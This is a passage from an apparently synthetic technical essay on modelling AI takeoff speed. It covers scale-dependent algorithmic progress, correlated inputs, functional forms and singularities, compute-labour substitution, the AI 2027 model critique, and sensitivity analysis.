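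They began with a small model of 3.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They replaced its modern components with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the effects were small. A newer activation function cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word positions cut it by a factor of 1.44. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes predicted a combined gain of 3.43, but reversing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33. Replacing one part of a modern design with an old one may cause compatibility problems that the complete old design did not have.

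Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older architecture. They trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the results. Prediction error above an unavoidable minimum scaled as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.089 for an early Transformer design. These exponents imply that when a Transformer's compute grows 10-fold, an LSTM's must grow about 21-fold (10^(0.089/0.067)) to keep matching its error. The Transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, even if its design stays the same.

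Extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, the move to Transformers saves a factor of 352. Better rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data save another 3.7, and this gain also depends on scale. Everything that works equally well at all scales adds about 2.6. The total is about 3,360, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of it depends on compute. (The paper's abstract still gives a total of 6,930, although its revised analysis gives 3,360.)

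The total is very uncertain because the largest Transformers in these experiments had only about 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way gives totals from 485 to 35,860, though scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured progress throughout that range. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and other advances since 2023. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in small-scale tests. Some well-known advances did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while others helped at every scale tested.

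The compute saved by better algorithms depends on scale, so software quality is not a single number that multiplies compute. Compared with an LSTM, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduce the compute needed by a factor of 6 to 8 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of more than 1,000 at the 2023 frontier. The measured rate of progress also depends on the older algorithm used for comparison. In one of the paper's examples, a series of ever-larger modern models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of 2.

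A modeller therefore needs to use the same reference for the distance and the growth rates. With these exponents, one OOM of compute for a Transformer is equivalent to 1.33 OOMs for an LSTM. If only physical compute grew, a distance of 4 OOMs of Transformer compute would take 6.0 years in the worked case. Converting the growth rate to LSTM terms but not the distance would wrongly shorten that to 4.5 years.

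Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an extreme case to show what can go wrong. They replace the usual formula for capability, A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, with:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The smaller of A and T limits the benefit from algorithms. Suppose that A is 1,000 and compute, T, is 10, so capability is 10 × 10 = 100. If T rises to 100, capability rises to 100 × 100 = 10,000. Someone who assumed the usual formula would divide capability by compute and conclude that algorithms had improved tenfold, from 10 to 100, although A had not changed. If compute then stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop too, and AI researchers could not increase capability by raising A further.

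Reality is presumably less extreme, but the effect could still be large in the worked case. If each OOM of compute growth appeared as a third of an OOM of software growth, as the comparison with LSTMs implies, then 0.22 of software's 0.48 OOMs a year would come from scaling up. Halving the growth of physical compute would then lengthen takeoff to 5.7 years. With physical compute fixed, software would improve by a factor of about 1.8 a year instead of 3 and, without extra help from AI, would take 15 years instead of 8.4 to cover the 4 OOMs. A model of a software intelligence explosion that starts from the historical software rate may therefore overestimate the initial rate of progress.

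Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Between 2017 and 2025, training efficiency rose 21,400-fold when compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold when compute was held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute constant lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to 13. Forethought suspects that an even larger share of progress depends on scale, because other studies find that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, gain more at larger scales. It also expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale, since a weak model rarely succeeds at a task and so gives the training process little to reinforce, but nobody has measured this dependence cleanly.

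Forethought argues that scale dependence could make a software intelligence explosion look either less or more likely. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which suggests that future progress would be slower too. But computers far larger than today's might make new kinds of algorithms worth finding, so past progress may not predict future progress well. Measurements support the first argument, while the second is mainly a reason to use a wider range for software progress at fixed compute.

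To test for scale dependence, researchers can train old and new algorithms at several sizes and plot performance against the logarithm of compute. The new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale if the lines are parallel, but not if they diverge. Researchers usually assume that better algorithms raise b in Ho and colleagues' capability equation, C = k ln F + b. If they raise k instead, the gain grows with compute. Ho and colleagues left this test for later work because it requires frontier models trained at very different scales. The similar slopes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are only weak evidence for parallel lines, because both families are Transformers from the same period.

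### Investment and other shared causes

Even if compute had no effect on algorithms, the two could grow together because the same investors pay for chips and researchers. Suppose an investment boom and a slump are equally likely, and that in the worked case the boom raises the growth of both physical compute and software by 0.2 OOMs a year, while the slump lowers both by 0.2. Takeoff then lasts 2.6 years in the boom and 5.4 in the slump. A modeller who draws the two growth rates independently would give each of these times a 25% chance instead of 50%, and would give the remaining 50% to a takeoff of 3.5 years, which cannot happen in this example.

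Software progress can also increase the number of chips, because companies can use the revenue from better AI to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual AI companies. This effect would make fast software progress and fast chip growth more likely to occur together.

A fixed stock of chips has the opposite effect, because training, experiments and AI systems doing research compete for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. A company like that could increase its training compute almost tenfold by stopping its experiments, but its software research would suffer. Growth in training compute would then predict slower software progress.

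Researchers can test whether spending drives both chip growth and software progress by comparing years or companies with similar spending. If the two no longer move together, spending probably explains the correlation. If they still do, one may be driving the other, or they may have a different shared cause. This test is hard to run with public data because there are few leading developers and they publish little about their spending.

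### Measurement errors that offset each other

Researchers often estimate software progress as whatever compute doesn't explain. Whitfill and colleagues do this by rearranging their equation:

software growth = (growth in time horizon ÷ benefit of compute) − compute growth

The benefit of compute, meaning the percentage rise in the time horizon when training compute rises by 1%, is estimated at 0.454. The resulting estimate of software growth is about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37.

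The formula subtracts compute growth to get software growth, so an error in the first causes an opposite error in the second. If physical compute grew by 0.1 OOMs a year more than estimated, software must have grown by 0.1 less. The sum is right either way, and so is the takeoff time if both trends continue unchanged. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 for exactly opposite directions to +1 for exactly in step. In the table, the growth rates of physical compute and software in the worked case each have a standard deviation of 0.1.

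| Correlation between the two rates | Standard deviation of the sum | 90% interval for takeoff time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (errors mostly offset) | 0.06 | 3.2 to 3.9 years |
| 0 (independent) | 0.14 | 2.9 to 4.4 years |
| +0.8 (rates rise and fall together) | 0.19 | 2.8 to 4.8 years |

The offset works only while the two rates add with equal weight. Suppose AI makes software progress four times as fast but does not affect chips and hardware. With the original rates, takeoff lasts 1.6 years. Moving 0.1 OOMs a year from software to physical compute lengthens it to 1.8 years, even though the total rate before the speed-up is the same. Uncertainty about the division between compute and software therefore matters more in models with strong research feedback.

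A different bias arises when developers choose how much compute or data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines this problem in the 2024 estimate of threefold yearly progress. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, a statistical model attributes some of the algorithms' success to the data and underestimates software progress. The model overestimates software progress if those developers use less data because they can win without it.

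Whitfill simulated the bias using the real dataset sizes and dates from that study, assuming a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A correlation of +0.5 between dataset size and the hidden quality of algorithms lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously, since they depend on how much algorithms differ between developers. He also can't say with confidence whether the real correlation is positive or negative. The possible ninefold overestimate mentioned earlier comes from comparing the 2024 study with experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but the two kinds of study differ in other ways too.

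A modeller can detect shared errors by resampling the underlying data many times and estimating both growth rates from each sample. If software growth tends to come out low when compute growth comes out high, the estimates share an error. Resampling would not reveal the bias that Whitfill describes, because every resample contains it. Detecting it requires experiments, an instrumental variable, or more varied data. Epoch AI notes that models trained with unusual amounts of compute for their year would help separate the two factors.

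### What correlation does to the distribution

The distance and the speed-up from AI (m) are the two most uncertain inputs in the hand-worked distribution, so a correlation between them matters most. Writing ρ for the correlation between their logarithms, the log-spread of takeoff time becomes:

τ²(takeoff time) = τ²(distance) + τ²(speed) + τ²(m) − 2ρ × τ(distance) × τ(m)

The last term has a minus sign because a longer distance increases takeoff time, while a larger speed-up reduces it. The median stays at 1.75 years whatever the correlation.

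| Correlation between distance and speed-up | τ | 90% interval | Under 1 year | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.51 | 0.76 to 4.0 years | 14% | 2% |
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.59 to 5.2 years | 20% | 6% |
| −0.5 | 0.78 | 0.48 to 6.4 years | 24% | 9% |

The correlation between distance and AI's contribution to research could be positive or negative. A longer distance takes AI further beyond its starting level, so its average contribution over the whole takeoff should be larger, which would make the correlation positive. But the distance might be long because each OOM of effective compute adds only a little capability, so AI needs more OOMs to reach the later milestone. AI's progress along the way would then do less to speed up research, which would make the correlation negative.

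A simulation that recalculates the speed-up as AI improves already includes the first effect but not the second, because the second concerns how much difference an OOM makes. For such a simulation, a negative correlation between the distance and the strength of research feedback seems a better default than independence, which would make the interval too narrow.

### When independence is good enough

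Small correlations change the result little. A correlation of +0.2 between distance and speed-up changes the interval from 0.59–5.2 years to 0.65–4.7, much less than a reasonable disagreement about the inputs' ranges would. Correlation also matters little when one input has little uncertainty. If hardware efficiency's growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.02 OOMs a year and software's has 0.1, even a perfect correlation raises the standard deviation of their sum only from 0.10 to 0.12.

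A forecast that continues past trends can also ignore the effect of compute growth on software progress, because the observed rate of software progress already includes it. Adding the two observed rates therefore gives the right total. The same sum gives the wrong answer for a chip shortage, a cap on training runs or a software intelligence explosion, because each of these changes compute growth and the modeller must then work out how software progress would change.

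In those cases, each simulation should draw r and the growth of the research inputs, compute and staff, then calculate software growth from them instead of drawing it separately. If part of software growth comes from scale, the model can add a fraction of compute growth to the software rate and treat that fraction as another uncertain input. The rest of the software rate must then be correspondingly lower to avoid counting the same progress twice.

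If two factors share a cause, such as investment, the simulation can draw one investment path and use it for both chips and hiring. If the errors in their estimated growth rates are related, it can draw both rates from the same resample of the data, which preserves their correlation without a separate estimate.

Sometimes a modeller has only a judgement that two inputs are related. One simple method draws two independent values, z₁ and z₂, from a standard bell curve, and then replaces the second with:

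ρ × z₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂

Suppose ρ is −0.5, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0.2. The distance is then one standard deviation above its median on the logarithmic scale, or 6.1 OOMs. The correlation changes the second value from 0.2 to −0.33, which lowers the speed-up from 2.2 to 1.7. With the speed before AI's help at its median, takeoff lasts 3.1 years instead of 2.5. If even the sign of the correlation is uncertain, the modeller can run the simulation with both a positive and a negative value and report both intervals.

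## Testing whether the equations determine the answer

Every draw in a Monte Carlo simulation uses the same equations, so extra draws cannot reveal a mistake in them. To test the equations, a modeller can keep the data and the present growth rate, replace an equation with another that fits both equally well, and run the model again. The more the takeoff time changes, the more it depends on the functional form (the shape of the equation, as distinct from the numbers put into it) rather than on the data.

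### Equations that agree now and disagree later

The software-only takeoff with the strongest feedback in the earlier table makes a good example. Physical compute is fixed and the returns to research, r, are 3.6. Software quality S starts at 1 and grows at a rate g of 5.49 a year at first. A constant k of 0.361 sets how much that rate rises as software improves. In the power-law equation used earlier, the rate rises exponentially with the logarithm of S:

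growth rate of S = g × exp(k ln S)

A second equation makes it rise in a straight line:

growth rate of S = g × (1 + k ln S)

When S is 1, its logarithm is zero, so both equations give a growth rate of 5.49. Both also give the same acceleration at that moment, so no measurement of today's rate or today's acceleration could favour one over the other. The same is true of a third equation, in which the growth rate levels off at twice its starting value:

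growth rate of S = g × (2 − exp(−k ln S))

| How the growth rate rises with ln S | First OOM | 4 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | 3.4 months | 5.8 months | 6.0 months |
| In a straight line | 3.7 months | 8.9 months | 14.5 months |
| Levelling off at double | 3.9 months | 12.1 months | 32 months |

Even after a tenfold improvement in software, the three predictions differ by only about two weeks. Estimates of past software progress vary too widely for anyone to reliably tell the equations apart by then. The predictions diverge later, with the fourth OOM taking 9 days under the exponential equation and 39 days under the straight-line one. Davidson and Houlden think software has 6 to 16 OOMs left. Over 12 OOMs, the longest takeoff is more than five times as long as the shortest.

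The choice of equation matters less when feedback is weak. With r at its central estimate of 1.2 instead of 3.6, 4 OOMs take 1.17 years under the exponential equation and 1.24 under the straight-line one, a difference of less than a month. Functional form therefore matters most when the distance is long or the model predicts a dramatic acceleration.

### When growth becomes infinite

The exponential equation reaches a singularity. The straight-line equation never does, although its growth rate also rises without limit. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord works out what separates the two. Suppose that software improves at a speed f(S) that depends only on how good it already is. Adding up the time for every small gain, as in the earlier formula for takeoff time, gives the time needed to reach infinity:

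∫ dS / f(S), from the starting level to infinity

If this integral is finite and progress never stops on the way, there is a singularity. The integral is finite if f(S) is S raised to any power above 1, but infinite if f(S) is S × ln S. In the second case, software quality grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. The straight-line equation belongs to this class.

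Economists usually assume a power law, under which all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord points out that this result depends on the power-law assumption. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the third, a power-law model would suggest a singularity, but the growth rate could keep rising by ten percentage points a month forever without producing one. He does not think S × ln S is especially likely. It could arise if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, but small changes in how hard research gets would produce a different equation.

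Ord's condition depends on the whole path to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without an assumption about functional form. He still counts increasing returns over some range as limited evidence for one. A takeoff time depends less on whether the equation has a singularity than on how it behaves between the two milestones. In the table above, the times from the equation with a singularity and those without one differ by days at the first OOM and by months at the fourth.

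### The time needed to go round the loop

Ord also argues that these equations leave out a basic feature of AI research, which is that feedback arrives in rounds. Researchers design an improvement, test it, train a system that includes it, and only then benefit from the better system. He calls the length of one round the generation time.

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, so the length of the rounds must shrink towards zero. Ord uses Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example of AI researchers who keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, and all the doublings together take four years. If the rounds shrink more slowly, with the nth round lasting 1/n years, the total time is infinite. If rounds have any minimum length, no singularity is possible,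 however much each round achieves.

The effect on a finite takeoff is smaller but still significant. Suppose software in the exponential equation improves at a constant rate during each round, and the AI researchers switch to the improved software only when the round ends.

| Length of each round | 4 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5.8 months | 6.0 months |
| 1 month | 7.1 months | 8.0 months |
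| 3 months | 9.0 months | 10.8 months |
| 6 months | 11.2 months | 13.0 months |

With three-month rounds, the equation implies that a full fourth round would add 14 OOMs. No plausible research programme adds that much in three months, so the estimated times for 12 OOMs are probably still too short.

The minimum length of a round depends on the kind of research. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, to months for better initial training, to seconds for changes to the software that directs a finished model. The shortest rounds cover only a small part of what improves AI, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also treats training runs that last months as a major obstacle, but finds plausible ways around it.

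Ord expects that AI would shorten the rounds until they reach some minimum. Growth would accelerate until then, continue at a high but constant rate, and slow as software approached its limits. The equation that levels off at double has this shape apart from the final slowdown, although the argument gives no reason to choose a factor of two in particular. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would let modellers replace a guess with a measurement.

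Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. The standard research equation accounts for duplicated effort with a constant exponent, λ. If λ is 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by a hundred always makes progress ten times as fast, even if there are already a trillion of them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot-making factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

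Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning anything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software for managing teams of AI agents. Useful research input is then the smaller of two numbers: how many researchers there are and how many this technology can support. If the technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

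In the worked example, if this limit applies from the start and the number of researchers who can usefully work together rises with the square root of software quality S, the 4 OOMs take 12.6 months instead of 5.8. If that number rises only with S to the power 0.28, growth is exponential and the 4 OOMs take 20 months. Both cases use the same r of 3.6.

Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. If so, past growth rates would not reveal which case applies, because the limit would start to matter only once there were very many AI researchers. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping. The experiment would also have to measure how fast better coordination tools raise that size. He also notes that AI could speed up research in ways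 that don't depend on the number of researchers, for instance if each AI researcher became more capable.

### Can labour replace compute?

Whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop a software intelligence explosion depends on how well AI labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put it into the research equation by defining research input as:

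E = (γ K^ρ + (1 − γ) L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. Enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, E cannot exceed a fixed limit, however much labour AI supplies. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), the form Ho and Whitfill used.

Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the simple equation. If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ) × r must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that research gets easier as software improves. In that case, human researchers alone would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

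These conditions concern the very long run. The next table applies the formula to the worked example, with equal weights on compute and labour, r still at 3.6 and λ at 0.5.

| σ | 4 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 8.1 months | 8.5 months |
| 1 | 12.6 months | 19 months |
| 0.83 | 17 months | 12 years |
| 0 | 3.4 years | 60 years |

The first three rows start with the same growth rate and the same acceleration. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.83 turns an explosion into a slowdown, but it adds only about four months over 4 OOMs. Over 12 OOMs it adds more than ten years. The last row errs towards fast progress because it keeps the initial fivefold speed-up. Extra AI researchers could hardly have produced that speed-up if labour could not replace compute at all.

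A σ of 0.83 corresponds to a ρ of −0.2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with this value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That figure depends on the weights as well as on ρ. With equal weights and no penalty for duplicated work, the maximum speedup is 0.5 to the power −5, or 32. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, it falls to about 8.

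Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They measured how companies changed their compute per employee when wages rose relative to the price of compute. If a 1% rise in relative wages leads a company to use 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. This method gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

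They then changed one assumption, measuring the input as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, which is research compute divided by training compute. Research on larger models needs larger experiments, so a given amount of compute may be less useful to researchers than it used to be. With this change, the same 27 observations gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

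The answers are opposite because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But near-frontier experiments grew so quickly that the price of one rose faster than wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is getting more expensive, they probably can't replace it with labour.

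| Version of the analysis | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but recalculating compute prices lowers their first estimate of σ to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. The standard error is about 0.1, so this version does not establish which side of the threshold σ is on. The difference may not matter much for limited increases in research input. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still let research input rise more than 300-fold before it reached the ceiling.

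The second version has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Getting the ratio wrong would do no harm if the true ratio were constant. But a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and that number is the input whose effect they want to measure. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the second version fits the data so closely.

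On the other hand, if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. Their paper is much better evidence that the answer depends on the specification than for either value of σ.

A model also cannot show whether a shortage of an input would prevent an explosion if its equations leave that input out. Tadepalli treats research tasks as complements, so tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest. He leaves out compute for experiments, so, as he states, his model does not describe when a shortage of it could prevent an explosion. An explosion in his model is therefore not evidence that there would be enough compute for experiments.

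### The curve behind AI 2027

A public dispute in 2025 showed how much one curve can affect a forecast. The AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, along with a model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% reliability.

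The forecasters gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.65 and so on. Infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value.

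The superexponential curve is Solomonoff's series with a different ratio, and it makes the forecast insensitive to inputs that ought to matter. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months of work, and another thought it would need 10 years, 80 times as long. From the model's starting horizon of 15 minutes, an exponential curve with the same initial doubling time reaches these levels after 45 and 73 months, while the superexponential curve reaches them after 29 and 37 months. These figures leave out any further speed-up from AI's help with research. Titotal reports that when someone lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

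The forecasters rightly treated the choice of curve as uncertain, but the original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential simulation. Titotal also ran a version of the test described at the start of this section, fitting two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted almost equally well, but the superexponential curve predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

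Titotal also criticized the model's more complex method. It appeared to start by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to predict when AI would match the best human. Titotal found that the simulation never used the result of that fit and instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project accepted that its code for AI's speed-up of research contained a bug, that its case for the superexponential curve was underdeveloped, and that it had combined the parts of the complex method badly. Fixing the bug alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. With Lifland's inputs, the simpler method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the group made all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small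 changes of its own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The group kept the superexponential curve and now thinks it should have given superexponential growth more than the original 45% probability. METR measures tasks by how long people need to complete them, so AI that outperforms people at every length of task would have an infinite time horizon. If AI reaches that point with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some stage have grown faster than exponentially. The group also argues that long tasks share more skills with each other than short tasks do, so learning to handle some very long tasks would help with many others.

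These are reasonable arguments for some curve that bends upwards. They do not show that the curve bends by the same percentage at every doubling, or that it had already started to bend at 15 minutes, and the date depends on both. Ord adds that an infinite time horizon would be less dramatic than it sounds. It would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but AI could still lack other abilities, such as learning continually from experience.

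The response defends publishing such models because the alternative is forecasting by intuition alone. That is fair, and publishing the code allowed titotal to find the bug. But if a model's predicted date depends on a curve that the forecasters chose by judgement, the forecast is still partly intuitive.

### A model with eight parameters instead of 33

Another way to test an equation is to remove as much of the model as possible and see whether the answer survives. Thomas Kwa did this with the AI Futures Model of December 2025, which succeeded the *AI 2027* model, in the METR note mentioned earlier. The full model has 33 parameters and his has eight. He was particularly worried about a parameter that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes. By his account, this parameter alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He therefore left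 out time horizons and modelled software efficiency directly:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. AI does its tasks so quickly that they never hold up the work, and people concentrate on the rest. If AI automates 90% of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. Automation depends on effective compute, C × S:

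f = 1 / (1 + (E½ / (C × S))^v)

Here E½ is the effective compute at which AI automates half of all tasks, and v sets how quickly the automated share rises from there. That share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5× a year |
| Tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
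| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | 2.6× a year until 2029, then slows from 2× in 2030 to 1.25× in 2058 |

Kwa describes the values as educated guesses taken from other timelines models and from asking around. For AI to go from automating 50% of tasks to 73%, software has to improve 67-fold at the slow end of the range for automation and 4.5-fold at the fast end.

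The median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032 (the note gives both "mid-2032" and "late 2032"). By 2035, most simulations have software at least a thousand times as efficient as in 2026, and research output 300 to 3,000 times as high. The date depends mostly on the speed of automation and on β. Slower automation and a higher β both delay it, but neither delays it very far alone. A β of 0.9 moves the median to 2034, and the median stays before 2036 unless 1/v is above about 3.6. Labour's share of the returns matters little, because compute and automated labour both grow quickly.

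Kwa also assumed that σ between labour and compute is exactly 1, whereas the AI Futures Model puts it slightly below 1. Lifland objected that with a value of 1, unlimited compute would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible, and he points out that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters. Over such a small range, a σ slightly below 1 makes little difference, as in the 4-OOM column of the earlier table.

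The note forecasts when AI will automate research, so it does not give a takeoff time. Kwa leaves out research taste, which drives the later part of takeoff in the AI Futures Model. He says takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste made research far more efficient.

Kwa's equations also rule out a software intelligence explosion. With staff and compute fixed, automation can raise the growth rate of software at most in proportion to S^(α × v), while increasing difficulty lowers it in proportion to S^β. Within his ranges, α × v is at most 0.35 ÷ 1.5, or 0.23, and β is at least 0.3. Software progress would therefore slow down in every simulation if staff and compute stopped growing. Kwa chose his assumptions partly to be conservative and acknowledges that the model cannot accelerate unless its inputs do. This is therefore not a flaw in his forecast of a date, but it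 means the forecast is not evidence against an explosion.

Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. His note shows that a date in the early 2030s does not require superexponential time horizons, full automation or superhuman research taste. It is weaker evidence that the date is right, because both models assume that compute keeps growing, that Jones's equation describes software research, and that automation rises predictably with effective compute. If one of these assumptions is wrong, both forecasts are probably wrong in the same direction. Kwa would have liked to check his model against earlier years, but thinks he probably can't because AI automated so little research before 2025.

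### Signs that a result is an artifact

A modeller can check for most of these signs without any new data.

- Another equation that matches today's growth rate and acceleration gives a very different takeoff time. The forecast should then include both equations, with a stated probability for each.
- The takeoff time hardly changes when the distance triples or the starting level falls a thousandfold. The date probably comes from a singularity in the equation.
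- A single step of the simulation adds more progress than the whole historical record. The equation has gone beyond the range where anyone has tested it.
- Adding a realistic delay before researchers benefit from better software moves the result by more than the width of its published interval.
- No combination of inputs within their ranges could have produced the opposite conclusion. A little algebra on the extreme values will often reveal this before the first simulation.
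- The conclusion reverses when the modeller measures an input in another reasonable way, for example by counting experiments instead of operations.
- Capability becomes infinite on one scale but stays finite on another. An infinite average time between errors, for instance, is the same thing as 100% reliability.
- Deleting a component that the write-up presents as evidence leaves the results unchanged.
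- The models that agree with the result use the same equation, or take their inputs from one another.

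## Measuring how much each factor matters

Which input matters most to a takeoff forecast can depend on why someone is asking. A government considering limits on chip production wants to know how much takeoff time would change if chip growth changed. A researcher deciding what to measure next wants to know how much of the forecast's uncertainty comes from each input. The answers can be very different. In the worked case, chips supply almost half of the speed, but their growth rate would add no uncertainty if it were known exactly.

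### How far the answer moves

An elasticity is the percentage change in a result when an input rises by 1%. In the worked case, write D for the distance and c, h and s for the growth rates of chips, hardware efficiency and software in OOMs a year:

takeoff time = D ÷ (c + h + s)

If D rises by 1%, takeoff time does too, so D's elasticity is 1. If s rises by 1%, the total speed rises by s ÷ (c + h + s) per cent, and takeoff time falls by the same percentage. Each growth rate's elasticity is therefore minus its share of the total speed.

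| Factor | Share of speed | Time saved if the rate is 1% higher | Share if software progresses ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of chips | 45% | 5.8 days | 10% |
| Hardware efficiency | 13% | 1.6 days | 3% |
| Software quality | 42% | 5.3 days | 88% |

The 1% here applies to the growth rate in OOMs. Raising any factor's yearly growth multiplier by 1% instead, for example from 3 to 3.03, adds 0.0043 OOMs a year and saves about five days. All three factors matter equally on that measure, so a modeller needs to say which quantity the 1% applies to.

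Research feedback makes takeoff time depend more on software and less on physical compute, as the last column of the table shows. Without feedback, stopping the growth of physical compute lengthens takeoff from 3.5 years to 8.4. When feedback speeds up software progress tenfold, stopping that growth lengthens takeoff only from 0.74 years to 0.84. This shift towards software occurs only if software progress does not depend on compute. If software growth is proportional to compute growth, cutting compute growth by 1% lengthens takeoff by about 1%, with or without the speed-up.

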